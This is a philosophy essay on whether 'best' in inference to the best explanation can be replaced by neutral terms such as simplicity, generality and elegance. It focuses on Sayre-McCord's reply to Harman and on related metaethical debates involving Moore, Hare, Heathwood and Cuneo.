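# Can the quality of an explanation be defined without evaluative terms? Simplicity, generality and elegance as measures of a better explanation

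## Best explanations, explanatory virtues and evaluative words

Inference to the best explanation is the practice of believing a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals would. Doctors reason this way when they make a diagnosis, and so did the physicists who first concluded that atoms exist. Philosophers disagree about how far to trust the method and about whether "best" expresses a value judgement here, as it ordinarily does. If it does, much of what people believe in science and daily life rests on value judgements. If it does not, a plainer description, such as "simplest" or "simple, general and elegant", should be able to replace it.

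The issue belongs partly to epistemology, the theory of knowledge, and partly to metaethics, which asks what value judgements are and whether any state facts. Some philosophers believe in electrons because of what they explain but doubt that there are any facts about value. In 1988 the moral philosopher Geoffrey Sayre-McCord opposed this combination, arguing that a list of what makes an explanation better still involves value.

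### A smashed window

A driver comes back to her parked car and finds the window smashed and her bag gone from the seat. A thief may have broken the glass and taken the bag, or a stray ball from the playing field next door may have broken the glass. Each hypothesis is a potential explanation, meaning that it would account for what she sees if it were true. She believes it was theft. A ball would account for the window but not the bag, so that hypothesis needs a further story, such as that a passer-by reached in or that she left the bag at work. The evidence doesn't rule these stories out, but she sets them aside because theft explains the scene better.

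A hypothesis can explain the facts and still explain them badly. In *Inference to the Best Explanation*, Frank Cabrera imagines that a bottle of beer vanishes from his refrigerator while he is out. Burglary by beer-loving aliens would explain the missing bottle, but he concludes that his wife drank it. The philosopher William Lycan describes this pattern of inference in four steps: certain facts need explaining; a hypothesis explains them; no available competing hypothesis explains them as well; so the hypothesis is probably true. The words "as well" introduce a comparison of how good the explanations are.

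The name "inference to the best explanation" goes back to a 1965 paper by the American philosopher Gilbert Harman, titled *La inferencia a la mejor explicación* in Spanish translation. He described inferring that a hypothesis is true from the premise that it would provide a "better" explanation than any other (the quotation marks are his). His examples are a detective who decides that the butler did it, a scientist who infers that there are atoms, and a listener who believes a witness because honest report is the most plausible explanation of the testimony. The listener loses confidence in the testimony if the witness turns out to have much to gain from being believed.

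Harman recognised that he needed an account of "better". He wrote that the judgement presumably depends on how simple and plausible each hypothesis is, how much it explains, whether it is ad hoc, "and so forth". He granted that the exact nature of these considerations was a problem, but said he would not discuss it further.

The car example shows what he meant. Theft is a simpler explanation than the ball, since it needs one event and the ball explanation needs two. It explains more, because it accounts for the missing bag as well as the broken glass. On a street where thieves often break into cars, it is also more plausible. Finally, it is less ad hoc. A hypothesis is ad hoc when its only use is to rescue a theory from an awkward fact, and the passer-by is there only to reconcile the ball explanation with the missing bag.

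If there is also a football on the back seat, theft leaves it unexplained, while the ball and the passer-by together explain everything but require a second event. Harman's considerations then favor different explanations, and he offered no method for combining them. *Inferring and Explaining*, a philosophy textbook that quotes his remark, lists three weaknesses in it: the list is incomplete, its items can conflict, and each of them is vague. Later in the same paper, Harman describes one hypothesis as beating another by being better, simpler, more plausible "and so forth", which puts "better" in the list beside the features that were supposed to explain it. He may have meant "better" as a summary of the other features or as a separate one, and much of the later dispute is about which is right.

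### Which "best"?

The easiest neutral replacement for "best" would be "most probable". Peter Lipton (2000) rejected this reading in *Inference to the Best Explanation*. He distinguished the likeliest explanation, which has the best chance of being correct, from the loveliest, which would give the most understanding if it were correct. The explanation that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power" is very likely to be correct but gives almost no understanding. If "best" meant "likeliest", Lipton argued, the method would be nearly trivial, like saying that great chefs prepare the tastiest meals. Scientists do infer the hypothesis they judge likeliest, but a model of inference has to describe how they arrive at that judgement.

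Lipton's argument is persuasive as far as it goes, and it makes a neutral replacement for "best" harder to find. Probability is a fairly clear notion, and many people would call it neutral. "Gives the most understanding" is less clear and less obviously neutral. Lipton also pointed out that scientists sometimes reject every available explanation, so inference to the best explanation licenses belief in the best one only when it is good enough. A neutral replacement therefore has to set a threshold as well as rank the explanations.

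Katrina Elliott, in *Inference to the Best Explanation and the New Size Elitism*, thinks that Harman conflated two ideas. One is that we should favour the hypothesis that would, if true, best explain the evidence, and the other is that we should favour the hypothesis that scores best for simplicity, plausibility and the like. Her example is the creationist proposal that the universe is under 10,000 years old and that light has been slowing down ever since it began. She argues that this wildly implausible account of how light from distant stars has reached us would, if true, explain the starlight just as well as the standard account does. She keeps the scoring and stops asking how well a hypothesis would explain the evidence. Not everyone will share her intuition about the starlight, and she leaves "explains better" deliberately vague, as Harman and Lipton did. But if she is right, someone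 who replaces "best explanation" with a list of features may be replacing the idea as well as the wording.

### The usual lists

An explanatory virtue is a feature, such as simplicity or generality, that people cite as making one explanation better than another. Paul Thagard (1978), in *A melhor explicação*, again a translated title, called the missing account of "best" the main weakness of Harman's thesis and tried to supply one from the history of science. He proposed three criteria:

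- Consilience measures how much a theory explains. One theory is more consilient than another if it explains more classes of facts.
- Simplicity, for Thagard, concerns the extra assumptions that a theory needs in order to explain those facts. The fewer it needs that apply only to one narrow case, the simpler it is.
- Analogy holds when a theory explains its facts in the way that some familiar theory explains others, as Darwin's natural selection resembles the selection that breeders practise.

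Lavoisier's theory of combustion illustrates the first two of Thagard's criteria. Lavoisier could explain why burning bodies gain weight by their union with oxygen, whereas defenders of phlogiston, a substance that burning bodies supposedly gave off, had to suppose that it had negative weight. Thagard denied that his criteria were necessary or sufficient conditions for being the best explanation, so anyone applying them has to weigh them against one another.

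Lycan wrote the list in his book *Judgement and Justification* (1988) as instructions. Stephen Stich's review of the book quotes several, including the rule that, other things being equal, one should prefer the simpler of two rival theories. Michael Keas's *Systematizing the theoretical virtues* (2017) gives one of the longest lists, with twelve virtues in four classes, and compares it with the five that the historian of science Thomas Kuhn named in the 1970s.

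| Author | Name for the items | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Harman | considerations | simpler, more plausible, explains more, less ad hoc, "and so forth" |
| Kuhn | criteria or values | accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity, fruitfulness |
| Thagard | criteria | consilience, simplicity, analogy |
| Lycan | rules or canons | simplicity, ease of testing, fit with what one already has reason to believe, and others |
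| Lipton | explanatory virtues | scope, precision, mechanism, unification, simplicity |
| Keas | theoretical virtues | fit with the evidence, plausible causes and depth; freedom from contradiction, internal coherence and universal coherence; simplicity, unification and beauty; fruitfulness, survival of tests and practical use |

Every list includes simplicity, and most include generality, under the names of scope, consilience, unification or "explains more". Only Keas includes anything like elegance, under the heading of beauty. Adolfas Mackonis (2011), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, deliberately leaves out beauty and elegance because he thinks they are too vague and that whatever is sound in them derives from other virtues such as simplicity.

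The terms in the middle column also differ in connotation. "Consideration" and "criterion" are neutral, "virtue" and "value" express approval, and "rule" is prescriptive. Authors have used all of these words for much the same items, so the choice of label doesn't show whether the items are matters of value.

Most writing about these lists concerns whether the virtues point to truth. Harman, Ranney and colleagues observe that anyone who prefers a hypothesis as simpler and less ad hoc faces two questions: what makes one hypothesis simpler than another, and why simplicity should be any sign of truth. The second question is important, but answering it does not show whether the virtues are evaluative. A property can be a good sign of something without being evaluative, as the red color of litmus paper is a good sign of acid.

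### Evaluative, normative and neutral

A word or claim is evaluative if it rates something as good or bad, better or worse, as in "that was a fine meal" or "his second argument is worse than his first". A claim is normative if it concerns what someone ought to do or believe, or has reason to, as in "you ought to pay her back" or "the jury has no reason to trust him". A word or claim is evaluatively neutral if it describes something without rating it, as in "the meal had four courses".

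Evaluative and normative claims often occur together, but they are different. One can think a burglar is better at burglary than his accomplices without thinking that anybody ought to hire him. Inference to the best explanation involves both kinds of claim, as well as neutral ones. The claim that the theft explanation needs one event and the ball explanation needs two is neutral. The claim that theft is the better explanation seems to be evaluative, and the claim that the driver ought to believe it is normative.

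A neutral word can be vague, uncertain in its application or open to dispute. "Bald", for example, merely describes, though people can argue over borderline cases. An evaluative claim need not be a matter of taste, since hardly anyone would dispute that a leaking bucket is a bad bucket. So the vagueness of Harman's list does not show that its items are evaluative, although it does leave room for value judgements to decide how they apply in unclear cases.

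Many cases are doubtful, including several on the lists. "Plausible" may mean "probable, given what we know", which sounds neutral, or "deserving of belief", which is normative. "Ad hoc" describes how an assumption came into a theory, but it is usually also a criticism. "Elegant" and "clumsy" seem to both describe and rate, and philosophers call such words thick terms. Statements about rules are also hard to classify. "A bishop must move diagonally" contains a "must", yet someone who dislikes chess and has no intention of playing can say it just to report the rule.

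Defining an explanatory virtue does not always remove the evaluative terms. Keas defines simplicity as explaining the same facts as rivals "with less theoretical content", which looks neutral. But he defines universal coherence as fit with other "warranted" beliefs, and a warranted belief is one that somebody has good reason to hold. His definition of beauty mentions the pleasure of "properly functioning" persons, and "properly" is evaluative. Lycan's rules are openly normative instructions about what to prefer, and he compared basic rules of this kind with moral norms.

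### Ratings and the features behind them

A kitchen knife is good because it is sharp, holds its edge and sits well balanced in the hand. Philosophers say that the knife is good "in virtue of" these features, meaning that the features make it good. They are all neutral, or nearly so, since a laboratory could measure the edge and the balance without any opinion about knives. Nothing else seems necessary. If two knives are alike in every such respect, and cooks use them for the same work, it makes no sense to call one good and the other bad. So the goodness of a knife can depend wholly on neutral features.

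People talk about explanations in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a walker who sees what looks like a portrait of Winston Churchill in the sand. An ant might have traced it by accident, but the explanation that somebody drew it is "much simpler, and therefore (you think) much better". Here "therefore" has the same function as "in virtue of", since the explanation is judged better because it is simpler.

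The implications for the word "good" are less obvious. "Good" does not mean "sharp", because good pillows and good butter knives are not sharp. A parent choosing cutlery for a small child can agree that a knife is extremely sharp and count that against it. So a rating can rest entirely on neutral features while the word that expresses it remains a word of praise. One reply is that these examples work only because they change the kind of thing being rated or its purpose. Once everyone knows that the knife is for chopping onions, and which features help with that, it is hard to say what "good" adds to the list of features.

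The same two positions are open about explanations, and they lead to two questions. The first is whether neutral words can replace "best" in "best explanation" without losing any of the phrase's meaning or function. The second is whether the features usually listed, such as simplicity, generality and elegance, are themselves neutral. If a perfect substitute for "best" turns out to be a word of praise, the replacement has not removed the evaluation. Even if "simple" is as neutral as "rectangular", the claim that being simple makes an explanation better might still be evaluative.

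## Sayre-McCord's argument that a list of virtues does not remove value

Sayre-McCord was answering Gilbert Harman, the philosopher who named inference to the best explanation. In 1977 Harman applied that method to ethics and asked whether anything we observe is evidence of moral facts, meaning facts about what is right or wrong. He set out his doubts in *Ethics and observation*, the opening chapter of *The Nature of Morality*, by comparing an observation in physics with a moral one.

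### The proton and the burning cat

A physicist sees a trail in a cloud chamber, an instrument in which passing particles leave visible trails, and thinks, "There goes a proton." Harman asks why the physicist has that thought. His training is part of the reason, but it is also reasonable to suppose that a proton caused the trail. The thought is therefore evidence for protons. If his training explained the thought equally well without any proton, it would not be evidence.

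Harman imagines that you see some children pour gasoline on a cat and set it alight. You think at once that this is wrong. To explain why you think so, we have to mention the children, the cat and your moral outlook. Harman sees no reason to add that the act really is wrong, because your outlook would produce the same thought either way. He considers that the children might do it because it is wrong, but replies that their belief that it is wrong explains their behavior. Numbers don't cause trails or thoughts either, but physicists need mathematics to explain what they observe, so Harman allows that observation supports mathematics indirectly. He finds no similar use for moral principles.

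Harman thought there could still be moral facts. Facts about the average American citizen never explain an observation, yet we believe in them because we can define them in terms of facts about individual Americans. Moral facts might similarly consist of facts about people's interests and roles, although Harman thought nobody could yet say precisely how. Critics have also questioned his assumption that evidence supports only what explains it. Sarah McGrath (2021), in *Moral Confirmation vs. Moral Explanation*, argues that if we drop this assumption, we can agree that observation tests moral principles much as it tests scientific ones.

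Harman's contrast depends on a ranking of explanations. On his account, the physicist's observation supports a theory only to the extent that the theory explains the proton's presence "better than competing theories can". Sayre-McCord asked what Harman was entitled to mean by "better".

### The argument in four steps

Sayre-McCord's "Moral Theory and Explanatory Impotence" (*Midwest Studies in Philosophy*) begins by strengthening Harman's case. Sara S. summarizes this part of the paper in a student essay, *On the Existence of Moral Facts* (2002). Nicholas Sturgeon had replied to Harman that the wrongness of an act does make a difference to what we think. If burning the cat had not been wrong, it would have had to be a very different act, and you would not have condemned it. Sayre-McCord agreed that this makes moral facts relevant, but he thought a sceptic could still call them unnecessary.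 We could learn to explain the color of the sky by the tastes of witches, so that it is blue when one witch chooses and gray when another does. Witches would then be relevant to our explanations, but we would have no reason to believe in them if some other explanation was as good or better.

The sceptic is relying on a rule that we should believe in something only if it has a role in the best explanation of what we observe. To apply this rule, someone has to judge which explanation is best. In the last section of the paper Sayre-McCord argues that this judgement already involves value. He expects the sceptic to answer that "best" merely sums up simplicity, generality, elegance, predictive power and the like, and he replies that such a list does not remove value. *A new argument for moral realism?* (2009), a post on a student's thesis blog, quotes the central passage at length. Its argument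 has four steps:

1. Some explanations are better than others.
2. Explanations are better in virtue of features such as simplicity, generality and elegance.
3. Evaluatively neutral features could not make one explanation better than another.
4. So simplicity, generality and elegance are not evaluatively neutral.

A sceptic like Harman can hardly deny that some explanations are better than others, since the rule about best explanations would then apply to nothing. The sceptic also supplies the list of features, hoping it will remove the value from "better". Sayre-McCord therefore has to defend only his claim about neutral features. In the passage he asserts that if the listed properties were neutral, they "could not account for one explanation being better than another".

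### Why the claim about neutral features is too strong

Kitchen knives are a problem for the claim that neutral features can never make one thing better than another. A knife is good because of features such as sharpness, which a laboratory can measure. If the claim were true, sharpness would have to be an evaluative property. The narrow angle of the edge would have to be evaluative too, because it makes the knife good by making it sharp. By the same reasoning, every physical feature that contributes to the knife's quality would be evaluative, down to the arrangement of atoms in the steel. Hardly anyone would accept that result.

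Harman's own account of good knives conflicts with the claim. He proposed that a good thing of a certain kind adequately performs the function of that kind, so a good knife cuts well and a good watch keeps accurate time. Whether something is a good knife is then a factual question. He added that a watch's goodness may explain none of our observations but may consist in facts that do, such as its accuracy, which explains why the watch keeps agreeing with the time announcements on the radio.

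People who reject Harman's view can also see the difficulty. In *Epistemic Reductionism and the Moral-Epistemic Disparity*, Chris Heathwood (2018) points out that some philosophers who think goodness is irreducible, meaning distinct from every natural property, are also hedonists. They believe that whatever is good in itself is good because it is a state of pleasure. Pleasure is a psychological state, and a psychologist can report that somebody is feeling it without evaluating anything. So even people who think no neutral description captures goodness usually accept that neutral features make things good.

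Sayre-McCord's claim is true if "neutral" means "making no difference to quality", as the color of a knife's handle makes no difference to how good the knife is. A feature that is neutral in this sense cannot make one explanation better than another. But then the argument shows only that simplicity and the other listed features do make a difference to quality, which is why people list them. It doesn't show that "simple" is a rating word in the way that "excellent" is. The argument reaches that conclusion only if "neutral" changes meaning partway through.

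### Value in the linking principle

Sayre-McCord's larger point, that a list does not eliminate explanatory quality, can hold even if this premise is false. Suppose a laboratory reports the edge angle, hardness and weight of two knives. The report does not include a judgment about which knife is better. To reach one, a reader must add that a narrower edge makes a knife better, at least for chopping onions. A parent choosing cutlery for a small child would accept every figure but reject that addition.

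The driver with the smashed car window can likewise report how many events each of her two hypotheses needs and which of the facts it accounts for. This comparison is as neutral as the knife report. It favors theft only if an explanation is better when it needs fewer events and accounts for more of the facts. Someone who rates explanations by how many people they involve could agree with the whole comparison and still prefer the hypothesis about the ball and the passer-by.

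The sentence "simplicity makes an explanation better" is a linking principle, because it connects a neutral feature with a rating. The improved argument locates the value in this principle, so simplicity itself can be as neutral as edge angle. The argument therefore does not require the implausible claim that every feature that makes something good is itself evaluative. It also explains why a list only seems to remove the value. Someone who offers "simple, general and elegant" as an account of "better" is tacitly asserting that these features make an explanation better, and that assertion contains the word the list was meant to explain, however long or precise the list is.

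The argument has a precedent in the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. Sayre-McCord describes Hume's point in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Moral Realism* (2005) that no "ought" follows from an "is" without another "ought". Likewise, no "better" follows from "simpler" without a principle linking them. G. E. Moore made a related point in 1903, known as the open question argument. Moore held that for any natural property proposed as the definition of "good", such as being pleasant, it still makes sense to ask whether things with that property are really good. If "good" meant "pleasant", asking whether pleasant things are good would be as empty as asking whether a triangle has three sides. "Theft is the simpler explanation, but is it the better one?" also seems to be a sensible question, and the answer may be no if there is a football on the back seat.

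The linking principle might still report a neutral fact in evaluative words. Harman objected to Moore that someone ignorant of chemistry can sensibly ask whether water is H2O, although water is H2O, so a sensible question does not prove that two words stand for different things. He also objected that Moore's followers have to show, not assume, that the question is open for every proposed definition. The question is plainly open for simplicity alone, but less obviously open for an explanation that does better on every feature a good theory would list. "A narrower edge makes a knife better for chopping" can plausibly be restated without evaluative terms as "a narrower edge helps a knife to chop", because everybody knows what chopping is and when it has succeeded. Whether the principle about simplicity can be restated in this way depends on whether explanation has a purpose as definite as a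 knife's.

The improved argument therefore shows that a list of features can replace "better" only with a linking principle, and that this principle is evaluative at least in its wording. It doesn't settle whether this wording refers to a special kind of fact. Sayre-McCord didn't need such a fact, since he was a naturalist, someone who holds that whatever exists is part of the natural world.

### "We like it more"

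Another way to remove the value from "better" is to treat it as a report about people. Calling theft the better explanation would then mean that the speaker likes it more, or that the speaker's society approves of it. Psychologists and sociologists could check such reports without having to believe in values.

Sayre-McCord rejected the proposal because someone who makes such a report, he wrote, has said only that "we happen to like one explanation more", not that it is better. Suppose the driver's brother thinks the ball is the better explanation. If "better" meant "the one I like more", both could be right, since she likes one and he likes the other, and they would have nothing to argue about. But they do argue, and each points to the bag or the football as a reason for the other to change their mind. The driver can also wish it had been the ball, because then there would be no thief in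 her street, and still think theft is the better explanation.

The proposal also weakens Harman's contrast between protons and moral facts. He thinks the physicist has evidence for protons because an explanation that includes a proton is better than one that doesn't. If "better" meant only that physicists like the explanation more, a moralist who liked explanations that mention wrongness would have the same sort of evidence for moral facts. A sceptic who wants to keep protons and give up moral facts needs a sense of "better" that doesn't depend on what anyone likes.

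These points count against treating "better" as a report of an attitude. They don't count against expressivism, the theory that a speaker who uses the word *expresses* approval without reporting it, as someone who says "Hurrah!" expresses delight without stating that they are delighted. Expressivists can say that the driver and her brother disagree because they approve of incompatible conclusions. The points also don't count against a definition of "better" that mentions no attitudes, such as the definition of a better baseball team as one that wins more games, which the 2009 blog post offers as a model.

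### From explanations to morality

Sayre-McCord used explanatory quality to defend moral facts. He argued that once we grant that some explanations are better than others, we have accepted one kind of value, epistemic value, which concerns the quality of beliefs, evidence and reasoning. He concluded that we should reject any objection that counts equally against every kind of value, because it would also count against epistemic value.

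Harman's challenge can also be applied to his own method. A proton helps to explain the physicist's thought. But we can explain the physicist's further thought that the proton explanation is the better one by the physicist's training, just as Harman explains your thought about the cat by your upbringing. The fact that the explanation is better seems to have no effect on the instrument or on the physicist's eye. Jeremy Koons argues more generally in *Do Normative Facts Need to Explain?* that facts about which beliefs are justified also cause nothing, so philosophers who evaluate beliefs cannot demand that moral facts cause something. Koons thinks we may have practical reasons to continue both kinds of evaluation even though neither explains events causally.

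Sayre-McCord suggested that we should accept certain evaluative principles because of their role in justifying, just as we believe in electrons because of their role in explaining. He gave a simplified example in which we defend our standards for explanations by showing that people who follow them can expect to satisfy more of their preferences in the long run. If a similar calculation favored cultivating a moral trait, such as honesty, we could defend that trait in the same way. He presented the example as optimistic, and few people would expect the calculations to give such clear results.

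Terence Cuneo turned the comparison into a full-length argument in *The Normative Web* (2007). A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets out its core: if there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts; there are epistemic facts; so there are moral facts. Cuneo defends the first of these claims by collecting six features that lead philosophers to doubt moral facts:

- Moral facts depend on ordinary descriptive facts.
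- They are supposed to motivate people by their nature.
- They apply to people whatever those people happen to want.
- They do not fit easily into a scientific picture of the world.
- They explain little or nothing.
- People disagree about them deeply and persistently.

Cuneo argues that epistemic facts, meaning facts about reasonable belief, have all six features, so anyone who rejects moral facts because of these features must reject epistemic facts too. The reviewer finds this hardest to accept for motivation and disagreement. We don't choose our beliefs as we choose our actions, so it sounds odd to say that evidence motivates us, and people seem to disagree less about evidence than about morals. Cuneo replies that the two subjects are too closely connected for either difference to be clear-cut. Moral disagreement, for instance, often involves disagreement about whether religious belief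 is credible. He also argues that nobody could give us a reason to deny all epistemic facts, since on that view there are no reasons to believe anything.

David Enoch, who defends the view that there are irreducible normative truths independent of what anyone thinks, regards Sayre-McCord's closing pages as an anticipation of his own argument, but he thinks they omit what most needs explaining. He asks what the indispensability of evaluative facts would consist in, why it would entitle us to believe in them, and why facts about our desires wouldn't do just as well. His own argument starts from deliberation, or working out what to do. Someone who deliberates seems to suppose that there is an answer to find. Enoch thinks that inference to the best explanation is legitimate because we can't avoid looking for explanations. We can't avoid deliberating either, so he concludes that belief in whatever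 deliberation requires is legitimate for a parallel reason. Justification, which was central for Sayre-McCord, matters on Enoch's account only because we deliberate.

Enoch's argument does little to answer the question about the virtues. If we can't avoid seeking explanations, we may be entitled to rely on the best ones, but that doesn't settle whether the simpler of two explanations is better, or what "better" means. His parallel is also open to doubt. Physicists need electrons because they can't restate their best theories satisfactorily without them. It is less clear that deliberation requires irreducible truths about reasons, since a person might work out what to do by asking what she most wants. Mikayla Kelley, in *Zetetic Indispensability and Epistemic Justification*, keeps the general strategy but replaces deliberation with inquiry. She argues that belief in irreducible normative facts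 is justified because creatures like us need it to inquire successfully. She intends this to avoid an overly practical account of what justifies our most basic beliefs.

### Could epistemic facts be neutral after all?

All of these arguments from epistemic to moral value assume that epistemic value is not just a matter of neutral fact. Heathwood denies this, although he believes in irreducible moral facts and so accepts the arguments' conclusion.

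Sayre-McCord applies Moore's open question test with some care. If a colleague who knows all the arguments tells a convinced hedonist that the pleasure people take in cruelty is not good in itself, the hedonist will think the colleague is mistaken, but not that he has failed to understand the word "good". Defining "good" as "pleasant" therefore fails the test. A definition of "uncle" passes it, since someone who insists that Joe is not an uncle because his sister's only child is a girl doesn't understand the word.

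Heathwood then tries out a definition of reasonable belief: a claim is reasonable for someone to believe just in case it is likely to be true, given that person's evidence. Sally sees from her window that the streets are wet. She agrees that, given this and everything else she knows, it very probably rained, but she denies that it would be reasonable for her to believe that it rained. Heathwood thinks that Sally sounds confused, like the person who is wrong about uncles. She could make sense by changing the topic, for instance if she meant that the belief would make her unhappy. As a remark about evidence it seems incoherent. So, he argues, "reasonable to believe" can be defined in neutral terms even if "morally good" cannot, and epistemic facts give no support to irreducible moral ones. Christopher Cowie has defended a similar disparity, treating reasons for belief as relations of evidential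 support. The reviewer of Cuneo's book also suggests that when we call one thing a reason to believe another, we often mean only that it raises the other's probability:

P(B | A and e) > P(B | e)

Here A is the supposed reason, B is what it supports, and e is the background evidence. Smoke is a reason to believe there is a fire because regularities in nature make fire more probable given smoke.

In *Moral Error Theory and the Argument from Epistemic Reasons*, Rach Cosker-Rowland argues that the case against reducing moral reasons applies equally to epistemic ones. One example directly challenges the formula. Being in your office today slightly raises the probability that you will die there today, but it doesn't seem to be a reason to believe that you will. Heathwood replies that it is a reason, but a weak one that the rest of your evidence easily outweighs. He adds that a counterexample would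 at most show that he had picked the wrong neutral definition, and that a corrected one would pass the test just as well.

In *Defending the Moral\Epistemic Parity*, Cuneo and Christos Kyriacou raise a further objection to the phrase "given that person's evidence". You walk into a room and seem to see a table, having missed a small sign on the way in that warns of a lifelike mural of a table. It seems reasonable for you to believe that there is a table, although on all the available evidence there probably isn't. They suggest that the definition must refer to the evidence you ought to take into account, and "ought" is normative. Heathwood answers that an unread sign isn't part of your evidence, because you neither know nor are thinking about what it says. This answers the objection about the sign, but the word "likely" raises a similar problem. If it refers to how often such things happen,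 it is neutral, but many scientific hypotheses have no such frequency. If it refers to how confident the evidence entitles someone to be, it looks normative again.

Even if Heathwood is right about reasonable belief, his result does not carry over directly to better explanations. Lipton's example of opium's "dormative power" shows that an explanation can be very likely and still be poor, and someone who says so is not confused. Keas counts beauty among the theoretical virtues and Mackonis leaves it out, but neither seems to misunderstand the phrase "better explanation". Like the hedonist and the colleague, they seem to share a concept and disagree about what falls under it. Under Heathwood's test, this suggests that no particular list of virtues gives the meaning of "better". A defender of neutrality could reply that Keas and Mackonis differ only over whether beauty is a sign of truth, but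 that would give up defining explanatory quality and use probability instead.

### An objection can survive being outweighed

Sayre-McCord's conclusion that we must reject every general objection to value also wrongly treats justification as all or nothing. The philosopher Hartry Field thought that belief in mathematical objects raises serious problems, and that these are reasons against the belief, which we have to weigh against the reasons for it. Someone may decide that science needs numbers badly enough to accept them anyway, but the problems still count against the belief.

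A sceptic might object to any supposed value that explains nothing we observe, yet still accept epistemic values because nobody can reason without rating explanations and evidence. The objection would still apply to moral values, which would need equally strong support of their own.

Sayre-McCord's argument is stronger against a strict version of the objection than against a mild one. A single exception refutes the rule that we should *never* believe in anything that has no role in explaining observations, and the quality of explanations may well be that exception. If a sceptic says only that having no such role is a reason for doubt, one exception shows just that the reason can be overcome. Harman's own position is closer to the milder one, since he already allows exceptions for facts definable in terms of others, such as facts about the average American.

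Sayre-McCord's encyclopedia article, which he revised in July 2026, makes the argument more cautiously. It starts from justification, and does not mention the list of virtues or claim that simplicity cannot be neutral. Sayre-McCord argues that anyone who holds that some evidence or arguments are good and others bad is making a value judgement, and that whatever shows such judgements are justified will be a model for defending moral ones. He grants that moral judgements might fail by the standards that epistemic judgements meet. He concludes only that "any quick dismissal of moral theory" as something that could not be justified is almost surely too quick. The wording predates the revision, since the 2009 blog post quotes the same paragraph from an earlier version of the article.

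The cautious version avoids the difficulty about knives, and it allows for Field's point because it commits us only to considering moral judgements, not to any particular conclusion about them. Heathwood's proposal would still affect how useful the model is to a defender of morality. If "reasonable to believe" does mean "likely to be true, given the evidence", then following the model in ethics would mean finding an equally neutral definition of "wrong", and Heathwood thinks that every such definition fails the test that his definition of reasonable belief passes.

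## Three ways to replace "best" by "simplest"

Heathwood argued that "reasonable to believe" means the same as a neutral phrase. Sameness of meaning is one ground for replacing an expression, but there are others. Someone who wants to replace "best explanation" by "simplest explanation" may have any of three proposals in mind:

- Definition: "best explanation" means "simplest explanation", as "bachelor" means "unmarried man".
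- Identity: the two phrases differ in meaning but pick out one property, as "water" and "H2O" pick out one substance.
- Elimination: whatever "best" means, we should drop it and infer the simplest explanation.

An objection to one of these replacements may not apply to the others. Lawrence Foster, in *Ethical Naturalism Revisited*, complains that critics of ethical naturalism often refute a definition of "good" and think they have refuted every neutral account of goodness. Below, "simplest" can stand for a longer list of features, each of which I will assume is neutral.

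### Definition

Moore's open question is the usual test of a definition like this one. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore (1903) distinguished three kinds of definition. Someone can announce that they will use "horse" for a hoofed quadruped of the genus Equus, and a lexicographer can report that most English speakers use it that way. Moore did not object to defining "good" in either of these ways. He denied that anyone could define it as we define a horse by listing its legs, heart and liver and how they fit together. We could think about horses just as accurately by thinking about these parts and their arrangement, he wrote, but we can substitute nothing for good in this way.

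Moore's main example is the proposal that to be good is to be something we desire to desire. When we ask whether some particular thing, A, is good, we may seem to be asking whether we desire to desire A. But we can also ask whether it is good to desire to desire A. That question is as easy to understand as the first, and it is plainly not the complicated question whether we desire to desire to desire to desire A. Moore concluded that "good" and "what we desire to desire" express different ideas, even if they apply to exactly the same things.

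"Simplest" fails the same test. In the example of the football on the back seat, the driver can grant that theft is the simpler explanation and still ask whether it is the better one.

Moore also argued that such definitions make disagreement impossible. If one philosopher defines "good" as "pleasant" and another as "desired", neither can prove the other wrong. They can argue only about how most people use the word. Likewise, if one scientist uses "better" to mean "simpler" and a colleague uses it to mean "more general", each is right by their own definition.

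A definition also gives no reason to prefer anything. Moore thought that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham may have defined "right" as "conducive to the general happiness" and then relied on the definition to show that general happiness is the right end of action. Moore objected that a fact about a word can't support a principle about how to act. If "best" means "simplest", then "the simplest explanation is the best" means only that the simplest explanation is the simplest. The linking principle becomes trivial and can't be used to recommend simplicity, so the definition leaves that recommendation out.

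The open question is not conclusive on its own. According to Sayre-McCord's article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers defend neutral definitions of moral words that are correct without being obvious. If they are right, a question can seem open even to people who use the words correctly. "Best explanation" might have such a definition too. But "simplest" is a poor candidate, because people regularly judge a less simple explanation better when it accounts for more.

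The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare thought that Moore was right to reject such definitions, but he based his reason on what people do with the word "good". In *The Language of Morals* (1952), he asks us to suppose that "good strawberry" means "sweet, juicy, firm, red, large and ripe strawberry". We often praise a strawberry by calling it good because it is sweet, juicy and so on. If the definition were correct, we would only be saying that it is a sweet, juicy strawberry because it is a sweet, juicy strawberry, which is not praise. So the definition would prevent us from praising strawberries for these qualities. The same goes for explanations. "Theft is the best explanation because it is the simplest" gives a reason for preferring theft, while "theft is the simplest explanation because it is the simplest" gives none.

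Foster replies that this argument would rule out good definitions. Hare accepts that "rectangular" means "rectilinear and having all its angles of ninety degrees". A geometry teacher may tell a class that a figure is rectangular because it has straight sides and four right angles. If we substitute the definition, the teacher says that the figure has straight sides and four right angles because it has straight sides and four right angles, which explains nothing. Yet the definition is correct. Foster adds that Hare has shown only that "sweet and juicy" fails to praise in one repetitive kind of sentence. "This strawberry is good because it is good" doesn't praise the strawberry either, and in ordinary sentences we often praise a strawberry by calling it sweet. Similarly, a scientist who tells a rival "yours is the simpler explanation" is usually praising it.

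Foster's reply works against Hare's argument as it stands, but the two cases still differ. Someone who agrees that a figure has straight sides and four right angles but denies that it is rectangular doesn't know what "rectangular" means. But a person can agree that theft is the simplest explanation, deny that it is the best, and still know what "best" means, because they may be thinking of a fact that theft does not explain. The teacher's "because" explains a word, while the driver's gives a reason. So Hare's substitution test counts against the definition only when combined with Moore's question. The philosopher Julius Kovesi warned that when one argument for a gulf between facts and values fails, people in this debate assume there must be another. Here the two arguments support each other only on the narrow point that "best" does not mean "simplest".

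According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, Hare held that "X is a good F" guides the choice of anyone choosing an F, but also acquires descriptive content wherever people agree on standards for Fs. If all the physicists in a laboratory prize simplicity, a visitor who knows this and hears them call an explanation the best available can infer that it is fairly simple, even if the visitor doesn't share their standards.

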